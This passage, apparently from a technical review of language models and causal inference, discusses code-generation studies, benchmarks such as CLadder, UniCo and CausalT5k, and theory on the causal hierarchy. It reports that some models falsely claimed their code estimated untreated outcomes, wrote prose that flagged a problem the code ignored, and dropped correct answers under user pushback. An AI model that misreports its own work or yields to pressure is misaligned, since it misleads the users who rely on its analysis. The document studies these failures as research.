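7. Full specification. The fifth and sixth hints together.

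The table gives the percentage of responses whose code estimated the right target.

| Hint | First set: child welfare | First set: healthcare | First set: employment | Newer set: child welfare | Newer set: healthcare | Newer set: employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Context | 51 | 57 | 51 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Context and target | 56 | 67 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
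| Context and detailed target | 68 | 72 | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Estimand and assumption | 93 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Procedure | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full specification | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The newer models can evidently estimate the right target, since they did so almost every time when given a few plain sentences about how decisions affect outcomes. Without that hint, they failed to infer the estimand from the purpose of the model.

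Some averages hide large differences between models. The 51% for child welfare with context comes from three models that were right at least 29 times out of 30 and three that were right at most twice. Without a hint, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 24 of 30 child-welfare responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7, while the other three newer models were right in 3 of 90 combined. In employment, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 29 of the first set's 36 correct responses.

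Zhang and Coston suspect that models did best in employment because researchers in causal inference have studied that dataset for decades, so the models may have learned about its problems in training. However, Zhang and Coston had disguised the data, and few responses named the source. The 2% result in healthcare may be less damaging than it looks. When fewer than one patient in a hundred has had the intervention, E[Y | X] and E[Y(0) | X] are almost the same for most patients, so the error matters mainly for the kinds of patient the programme tends to enrol. In child welfare, where officials had investigated half the cases, the error could affect a large share of the predictions.

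### Prose that names the problem, code that ignores it

Without a hint, many of the newer models' responses included an explanation that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but their code still trained on those outcomes. These made up 86 of 150 responses in child welfare (57%), 60 of 150 in healthcare (40%) and 21 of 150 in employment (14%). A reader who checked only the explanation might have assumed that the code accounted for the effect of past decisions.

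In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, 25 of the 60 healthcare cases and all 21 employment cases, the response stated that its predictions were not for outcomes without the intervention. One explained that its model predicted earnings under the historical mix of enrolment and non-enrolment. Stating this interpretation is better than leaving it out, but the user still has a model unsuited to the decision they described.

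False claims were rarer. In the first set of models, they were more common with the three context hints (8.1% of responses) than with no hint (3.8%). Almost all were claims that the model predicted outcomes without the intervention when its code did not. Even so, in every setting, more than half of the first set's responses with these hints had code for the right target. With the same hints, the newer models made such claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses.

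Correct code also often came without a full explanation. When the hint was to train only on untreated cases, nearly every response did so, but only 2.4% of the first set's correct responses and 21% of the newer set's named any assumption that makes this procedure valid. If hotline workers had acted on something missing from the records, such as the caller's tone of voice, a model trained on the untreated cases could predict poorly for the treated ones.

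Asking models about their own code was an unreliable way to check it. In a follow-up with the first set, Zhang and Coston asked how confident each model was that its choice of training data avoided the distortion, and allowed "N/A" if the code didn't try to avoid it. Models answered "N/A" for 306 of the 410 responses with the wrong target, but also for 104 of the 830 with the right one. In 331 cases, a model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but gave a level of confidence when asked to choose from categories.

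The 0% without a hint seems defensible, even though the user asked for a model of re-referral and got one. The request also gives the purpose, to inform screening decisions, and a prediction that already includes the benefits of past investigations is a poor basis for deciding whom to investigate. The wording is more ambiguous in the employment example. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that an agency might prefer to help those who would gain most from training, which would make the target a conditional ATE rather than E[Y(0) | X]. They stipulated that the agency wanted to serve people with the lowest expected earnings without the programme, but a model could not reliably infer this without the hint. Stating the assumption or asking the user would have been a good response.

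They advise analysts to describe the target in both words and notation, say which records to train on and why, and then check the code. They have not tested whether this advice improves analysts' work.

### Analysts who follow the agent's choice

A randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), suggests that analysts often leave the choice of estimand to the model, although they could in principle correct it before acting on it. Fifty causal inference practitioners used an AI coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue the programme.

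*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists several decisions that each analyst had to make, each with two defensible options. One was whether to compare farms' productivity levels, with adjustment, or to use difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time. Another was whether to assess the programme for the full membership or only for the enrolled farms, which is in effect the choice between the ATE and the ETT. For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

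On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The coin flips for these decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations.

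Many of the analysts may have had no view of their own. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. When they had taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The agent had instructions to favour one option, which an ordinary assistant would not have, and the trial used a single task with synthetic data. But an agent without such instructions still chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so analysts who defer to it would mostly end up estimating the same quantity, whatever question they started with.

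## Why a language model may answer with the conditional difference

A language model given the clinic's graph and probabilities should calculate the drug's average effect on recovery as 0.18. If it answers −0.012, it has given the conditional difference, which only compares recovery rates between patients on and off the drug. This comparison may have been right for most of the questions in its training, or test questions may contain patterns that make further work unnecessary. The model may also treat evidence of an association as the answer to a causal question, and some researchers think that training on text cannot teach a model to distinguish association from causation. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence for them is indirect because tests mostly record whether an answer was right, and rarely whether a wrong answer equalled the conditional difference.

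### Questions that need only a subtraction

Dai and colleagues, whose program UniCo generates causal questions for training and testing, call a question "causally naive" if it belongs to a higher rung but a lower-rung calculation answers it exactly. They find naive questions about the ATE by using Rule 2 of the do-calculus to check for open back-door paths. The clinic's question is not naive, because the path through severity is open. An ATE question about a treatment with no causes in the graph is always naive, because the treatment has no back-door path.

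UniCo draws its graphs at random, with three to ten yes-or-no variables and at most two direct causes for each. Naive questions are common in such sparse graphs. They made up 57.9% of the intervention and counterfactual questions, and the share fell to 37.9% after Dai and colleagues had the program reject many of them. The table gives the percentage of naive questions for nine of the twelve question types, along with the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before any training on UniCo.

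| Question type | Naive before filtering | Naive after filtering | Accuracy on naive questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 73.5 | 39.2 | 48.6 | 17.8 |
| Conditional ATE | 82.3 | 36.0 | 32.8 | 7.3 |
| Joint effect of two treatments | 56.2 | 32.9 | 56.3 | 15.7 |
| ETT | 73.5 | 36.8 | 46.5 | 6.0 |
| Counterfactual probability | 35.6 | 26.6 | 44.0 | 12.1 |
| NDE | 95.5 | 88.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
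| NIE | 95.5 | 90.1 | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| PN | 0 | 0 | – | 18.5 |
| PS | 0 | 0 | – | 21.6 |

The other three types are yes-or-no questions about the graph, such as whether an effect is identifiable. Dai and colleagues aimed for a naive share below 30% for every type, but six of the twelve still exceed it.

"Naive" means different things in different rows. An ATE question is naive when the conditional difference is exactly right, whereas an NDE or NIE question needs only that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome once the treatment is held fixed. The clinic example meets the second condition, because holding the drug fixed closes the path from aspirin back through the drug and severity to recovery. Its NDE and NIE questions would therefore count as naive, although the answers are 0.08 and 0.04 and the conditional difference is −0.012. The 57.9% thus overstates how often a plain subtraction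 works. For ATE questions, the relevant figure is 73.5%.

Qwen3-8B did much better on naive ATE questions, where the conditional difference is the right answer, than on the others. We would expect this if it often subtracted one conditional probability from the other. But it still failed more than half of the naive questions, so some of its errors must have another source, likely arithmetic. On UniCo questions about the observed difference itself, it was right only 23.4% of the time. A program that always calculated the conditional difference correctly would score at least 39.2% on the filtered ATE questions, while Qwen3-8B scored 29.9%.

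Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 66,603 UniCo questions with worked solutions from larger open models. They also tested GPT-5.4-mini, without this training, on 100 questions of each type. The figures are again percentages of correct answers.

| Question type | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | 23.4 | 49.5 | 39 |
| ATE | 29.9 | 62.8 | 58 |
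| Conditional ATE | 16.5 | 45.1 | 42 |
| Joint effect of two treatments | 29.1 | 58.2 | 55 |
| ETT | 20.9 | 55.3 | 41 |
| Counterfactual probability | 20.6 | 34.7 | 36 |
| NDE | 13.2 | 50.7 | 52 |
| NIE | 7.1 | 42.7 | 35 |
| PN | 18.5 | 36.9 | 31 |
| PS | 21.6 | 40.4 | 40 |
| All 18 types | 25.1 | 53.0 | 46.1 |

(The NDE and NIE figures need some caution. The accuracies in the first table imply an overall score of about 7.1% for the NDE and 13.2% for the NIE, the reverse of the second table, so one of the two sources probably has its labels swapped.)

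The gains show that a small model can learn to do more than subtract. Even if the trained model answered every naive ATE question correctly, it would still have had to solve at least 38% of the others to reach 62.8%, compared with 17.8% before. For the ETT, the same reasoning gives at least 29%, up from 6%.

It is less clear that naive questions teach models to subtract in the first place. Dai and colleagues tested this by training on an equally large set with the natural share of naive questions. Accuracy was 1.7% lower than with the filtered set. They had predicted a drop, but this one is small compared with the gain from training at all.

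### A chain with one subtraction

Worked solutions can also hide the difference between estimands. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) includes two solutions to questions from CLadder, a generator of yes-or-no causal questions that Jin and colleagues released in 2023. In one question, a husband may set an alarm clock, and both he and his wife affect whether it rings. The alarm rings 51% of the time if he sets it and 42% if he does not. Nothing confounds the husband and the alarm, so subtracting these figures correctly gives an ATE of 0.09.

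The other question uses made-up words. Rixq affects zuph, zuph affects xevu, and the causal graph has no other arrows. The probability of xevu is 48% without rixq and 36% with it. The question is whether rixq negatively affects xevu through zuph. The solution identifies this as a question about the NIE, subtracts 48% from 36% and answers "yes".

The subtraction is right here too. With X for rixq, M for zuph and Y for xevu, there is no arrow from X to Y, so changing X makes no difference to Y once M has its value. That gives

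Y_{0,M_1} = Y_{1,M_1} = Y_1

and therefore

NIE = E[Y_{0,M_1} − Y_{0,M_0}] = E[Y_1 − Y_0]

The indirect effect is the whole effect. Because nothing confounds X and Y, it also equals the conditional difference, 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12. (The solution has −0.13, perhaps because the generator rounds the percentages it prints.)

But the formula in the printed solution, E[Y_{0,1} − Y_{0,0}] in the notation used here, gives the effect of the mediator on the outcome, not the NIE. It switches zuph from 0 to 1 for everybody, so it leaves out how far rixq changes zuph. Suppose zuph occurs in 80% of cases without rixq and 20% with it, and xevu has a probability of 32% without zuph and 52% with it. These numbers reproduce the 48% and 36% in the question. The NIE is still −0.12, but the printed formula equals +0.20, so anyone who evaluated it as written would answer "no".

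Gui and Ji fine-tuned models on step-by-step solutions in this format. Such a solution names one estimand, writes down another, and then reaches the correct answer by a subtraction that can't be derived from either estimand without the graph. A model can learn to do the subtraction from such a solution without learning when it is valid.

### Answer keys

The official answer to some test questions is the conditional difference, even when it is wrong or when nobody can tell whether it is right. In an appendix, Dai and colleagues discuss a question from CaLM, the benchmark in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*. Education affects job title and salary, and income affects job title. The probability of a low job title is 0.3018 for people with high income and 0.6564 for people with low income. The official answer for the ETT is −0.3546, the conditional difference. If "salary" and "income" are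 the same variable, education is a confounder and the question lacks the numbers needed to adjust for it. If they are two variables, nothing confounds income and job title, and −0.3546 is right.

To estimate how common such faults are, Dai and colleagues checked 50 random questions each from CLadder, CaLM and UniCo by hand. They found eight faulty questions in CLadder: two without enough information, five with ambiguous wording and one with a wrong answer. In the question with the wrong answer, an event has a probability of 58% in 52% of cases and 23% in the rest. Its overall probability is therefore 41.2%, but the answer key lists the event as more likely than not. They found four ambiguous questions in CaLM and no faults in UniCo.

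Two of their own judgements are open to question. They consider one CLadder item unanswerable because it gives no probabilities for the mediator. But the item describes a chain, like the rixq question, and the indirect effect in a chain can be calculated without those probabilities. The outcome has a probability of 3% both with and without the first variable, so the indirect effect is 3% − 3% = 0, and the official answer, "no", is correct.

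UniCo's counterfactual questions also depend on an assumption about background terms. Its solver uses a separate draw for each combination of causes, as in the separate-draws clinic. This assumption would make the clinic's PN 0.671 instead of a range from 0.432 to 0.871. The code version of a sample question includes these draws, but the symbolic version gives only the graph and the probabilities, which are not enough to determine a single answer. A model that answered the symbolic version with a range would therefore be correct but marked wrong.

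### Patterns in CLadder

CLadder builds each question from templates. It chooses a question type, a graph, a story and a set of probabilities, then writes them out in English and computes the answer. The ten question types cover the three rungs and include the ATE, the ETT and the natural effects. Anyone can generate new questions, so memorising old ones should not help a model. Researchers have used CLadder data in more than 20 further evaluations.

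In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) audited the generator by producing 9,866 new questions and looking for shortcuts. Many ATE questions begin with the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it. Comparing these two numbers, and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease, gives the right answer almost every time, even though some questions contain as many as seven probabilities. The same is true of ETT questions.

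The yes-or-no format helps explain this, because the conditional difference gives the right answer whenever it has the same sign as the ATE. Suppose the clinic's doctors gave the drug to 30% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones, instead of 20% and 80%. The conditional difference would be 0.552 − 0.500 = 0.052, less than a third of the ATE of 0.18, but the answer to "Does the drug increase recovery?" would be "yes" with either number. A question like this can show that a model skips the adjustment only if the confounding is strong enough to reverse the sign.

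Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees. It received only surface features: the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the last one, products and comparisons of these, and the presence of words such as "increase". It answered 87% of the questions correctly. The table compares this percentage with those of four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder and of GPT-5.5, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

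| Question type | Random forest | Four open models | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 96.8 | 79.5 to 97.3 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| ETT | 99.0 | 47.5 to 60.8 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| NDE | 81.2 | 51.2 to 70.7 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| NIE | 81.5 | 49.0 to 60.2 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 39.8 to 66.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 54.5 to 63.2 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
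| All ten types | 86.8 | 52.1 to 63.9 | 81.4 | 94.7 |

The program gets a perfect score on collider bias because, without using the numbers, it always answers "no" when asked whether one variable affects the other and "yes" when asked whether it does not.

Models can learn such patterns quickly. After fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four open models scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. They improved at about the same rate, although the largest has roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest. CLadder data has been public since 2023, and copies are widespread. Clarke and colleagues conclude that newer models have most likely been trained on some of it and learned its patterns.

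This explanation seems unnecessary for the ATE. The open models scored between 79.5% and 97.3% without any known exposure to CLadder. Models evidently compare the two probabilities anyway, either by default or because they detect that nothing confounds the comparison. We cannot tell which from the yes-or-no answers.

The table also contains evidence that strong models do not rely only on surface patterns. On deterministic counterfactual questions, the random forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 94% with reasoning and 70% without it. The model had seen the same CLadder data in training, if any, in both cases, so memorised patterns do not easily account for the 24-point gain. They remain a possible explanation, because the fine-tuned models may have learned patterns too subtle for the random forest to detect.

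### Deleting the graph

If models reason from the causal graph, removing its description should lower their accuracy. Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the graph, the sentence that rules out unmentioned factors, or both. Across five frontier models, overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers infer that the models are unlikely to be reasoning causally.

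That inference is too quick for naive questions. The graph in the alarm-clock question confirms that the two ringing rates measure the husband's effect, but it does not change the answer. A statistician who saw only the two rates and had to answer yes or no would give the same answer. It would be more informative to delete the graph only from questions where adjustment reverses the sign, and to allow "the effect is not determined" as an answer.

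The researchers next removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy dropped further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, although they had expected it to fall to 50%. When only one number is missing, a sensible guess can beat chance. If the outcome has a 90% probability without the treatment, for example, the treatment is more likely to lower that probability than to raise it. Scores above chance with every number missing are better evidence of a shortcut. One possible shortcut comes from the generator's "easy" setting, where the causes in each story always act in the same direction, so a model that recognises the story can often guess the answer.

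Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects on accuracy. On one first-rung question, GPT-5.2 was right in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it wrong almost every time. On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right in 8% of runs. These runs apparently did not use extended reasoning. On questions of this type, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 74.9% to 99.1%, so the model may be this sensitive to wording mainly when it answers without reasoning.

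### CounterBench

If models had learned causal reasoning in general, they should also do well on other causal tests. Clarke and colleagues tested this on CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions about invented variables, which other researchers built independently of CLadder. The nine commercial configurations scored between 48.6% and 52.2%; guessing would score 50%. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%.

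This apparently damaging result may be partly due to the prompt or to how the researchers extracted the answers. The scores are suspiciously uniform. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, released years apart, differ by only 3.5 points. When Dai and colleagues ran the same 1,200 questions, two of the open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 58.2% and 68.3%, compared with 50.4% each in the audit. The audit's prompt required a one-word answer, at least for the commercial models.

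Some of the questions may also have more than one defensible answer. Dai and colleagues give an example in which Blaf causes Ziklo, either of them causes Trune, and Trune causes Vork, which causes Lumbo. The question is whether Lumbo would occur without Ziklo, given that someone has observed Trune. The official answer is "yes". That is correct if "causes" means that the effect always follows and never happens otherwise. Trune then implies Blaf, and Blaf would have produced Trune, Vork and Lumbo even without Ziklo. But if Ziklo can happen without Blaf, Ziklo may have been the only cause of Trune, and the answer could be "no".

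The audit is therefore a good reason not to treat a high CLadder score as proof of causal reasoning. It is weaker evidence of how any particular model reaches its answers. Clarke and colleagues themselves cite an earlier analysis that ranked CLadder among the reasoning benchmarks least open to shortcuts.

### Accepting an association as a cause

A model may also endorse a causal claim from evidence of an association alone, even if it can explain confounding. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call this "rung collapse" in *CausalT5k*, meaning that the model answers a second- or third-rung question with evidence from a lower rung. Their benchmark has 5,147 cases in ten domains, from medicine to sport, each with a short scenario and a causal claim. "Sheep" cases describe one of eight valid designs, such as a randomised trial, and "wolf" cases contain one of ten traps, such as confounding or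 reverse causation.

In one scenario, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model that accepts the ball as the cause gets the case wrong. For second-rung traps, a reply gets full credit only if it identifies the problem, states what information is missing and does not endorse the claim. A general remark that more research is needed does not count. Third-rung cases have three possible labels (valid, invalid and conditional) because the facts do not always determine the counterfactual.

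To measure rung collapse, Geng and colleagues selected 1,360 second-rung cases in which an association makes a false claim tempting.

| Model | Claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.5% |

The better models rarely made the mistake, though none of the models tested was newer than GPT-5.2. But the right answer in these cases is always "no", so a model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score. Claude Haiku 3.5 showed some of this bias on a separate set of 100 valid and invalid claims, rejecting 96% of the invalid ones but accepting only 40% of the valid ones. It even rejected the claim that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary.

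Some of the collapses are debatable too. All six models accepted the claim that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. The official answer is "invalid", because the scenario does not compare this policy with alternatives. A reader could reasonably accept the claim as history and reject it only as a complete explanation. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 were about history.

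In other cases, the models identified the flaw without changing their conclusion. This happened in about half of 1,000 second-rung cases given to five models, which detected the trap 77% to 91% of the time. One case involved the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates. GPT-4o wrote that national wealth drives both, but concluded that "the evidence weakly supports a positive relationship" between them. Zhang and Coston found a similar mismatch between models' explanations and their code.

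The two measures are hard to reconcile. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted 1.5% of the tempting claims, but on the 1,000 cases it left a detected flaw uncorrected 55% of the time. Geng and colleagues also cite a "residual" collapse rate of 55% to 70% from a companion study on the same 1,360 cases. These percentages evidently depend heavily on the choice of cases, models and scoring, so none of them is a general rate of rung collapse.

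A model may also give the wrong answer under pressure from a user. On 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after the user pushed back without offering new evidence, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%.

CausalT5k does not directly test numerical answers. Its answers are labels such as "yes" and "conditional", so a model can show rung collapse without calculating a conditional difference. The benchmark does support the more general point that recognising a confounder and acting on it are separate abilities.

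### What training data can teach

The most general explanation is that no amount of text can supply what a causal answer requires. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records alone are not enough to predict this, because customers will react to the new price. Bareinboim and colleagues made this point precise by proving the causal hierarchy theorem.

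A higher rung "collapses" to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every other model that agrees with it on all lower-rung questions also agrees with it on all higher-rung questions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a formal statement of the theorem, which is that the models for which this happens have measure zero. This means that a model picked at random from a continuous distribution over all possible models would have zero probability of being one with a collapse.

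*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, observational data (the first rung) never determine every interventional distribution (the second). In some models, however, experimental data do determine the answer to every counterfactual question (the third). If a model involves no chance, for instance, everybody has the same background values, so an experiment reveals both Y_1 and Y_0 for everybody.

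*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions can be missing from observational data. It constructs a family of models with n variables in which a description of fixed length covers all the observational answers, but the interventional answers need a number of bits that grows with the square of n. Even unlimited observational data would not supply those bits. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that training on prediction can fail to produce competence about interventions, but not how often it does.

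The theorem requires causal assumptions, and text can contain them. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole", because the theorem otherwise seems to imply that language models, which learn by predicting text, will never be able to answer causal questions, however large they are. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and analysing the data, or by reading it in an encyclopedia. The sentence "temperature falls as altitude increases" is data for a language model, and it also states a causal fact about the atmosphere.

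To formalise this, Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about other structural causal models. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly when such facts are correlated in the training text. On this view, a language model is a "causal parrot" that repeats causal knowledge without understanding it. Since text also contains false causal statements, the model will sometimes repeat those too.

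Their conclusion that language models "cannot be causal" is stronger than their own definitions allow. They call a model causal with respect to a query if it can answer it with the right second-rung fact, regardless of where that fact came from. A model that has learned the correct result of a drug trial from text would therefore be causal with respect to the drug's effect.

One reply to the argument from training data is that text records interventions as well as observations. Medical journals report randomised trials, engineers describe what happened when they changed a setting, and textbooks explain which comparisons are confounded. These texts contain second-rung information about the drugs and machines they describe, and the theorem does not prevent a model from learning it.

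The other reply is that a prompt can supply the causal assumptions. CLadder and UniCo questions state the graph, and in the clinic example the graph and probabilities determine the ATE, which is 0.18 by the back-door formula. A short program with no causal knowledge of the world could calculate it. When a model given the same information answers −0.012, the theorem cannot explain the error, because the prompt contained everything required to calculate the ATE.

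Reciting causal facts also fails to explain how models perform on invented stories. A model that relied on remembered facts about smoking or vaccines should do worse when the story reverses them. But Gui and Ji report that GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning, scored 70.0% on CLadder questions that fit common sense, 71.2% on those that contradict it and 72.4% on those with nonsense words. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94% and 95% on all four published versions of CLadder, including one that contradicts common sense. Models may instead be reciting a method, such as how to adjust for a confounder, or following one of the patterns from the audit. A model that recites a method will still answer correctly if the method is right and the model applies it correctly to new numbers.

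The theorem does apply if the prompt gives only the recovery rates of 52.8% and 54.0%, without severity or the graph. No text describes this invented clinic, so the model cannot get the missing assumptions elsewhere. The correct reply is that these rates do not determine the average treatment effect.
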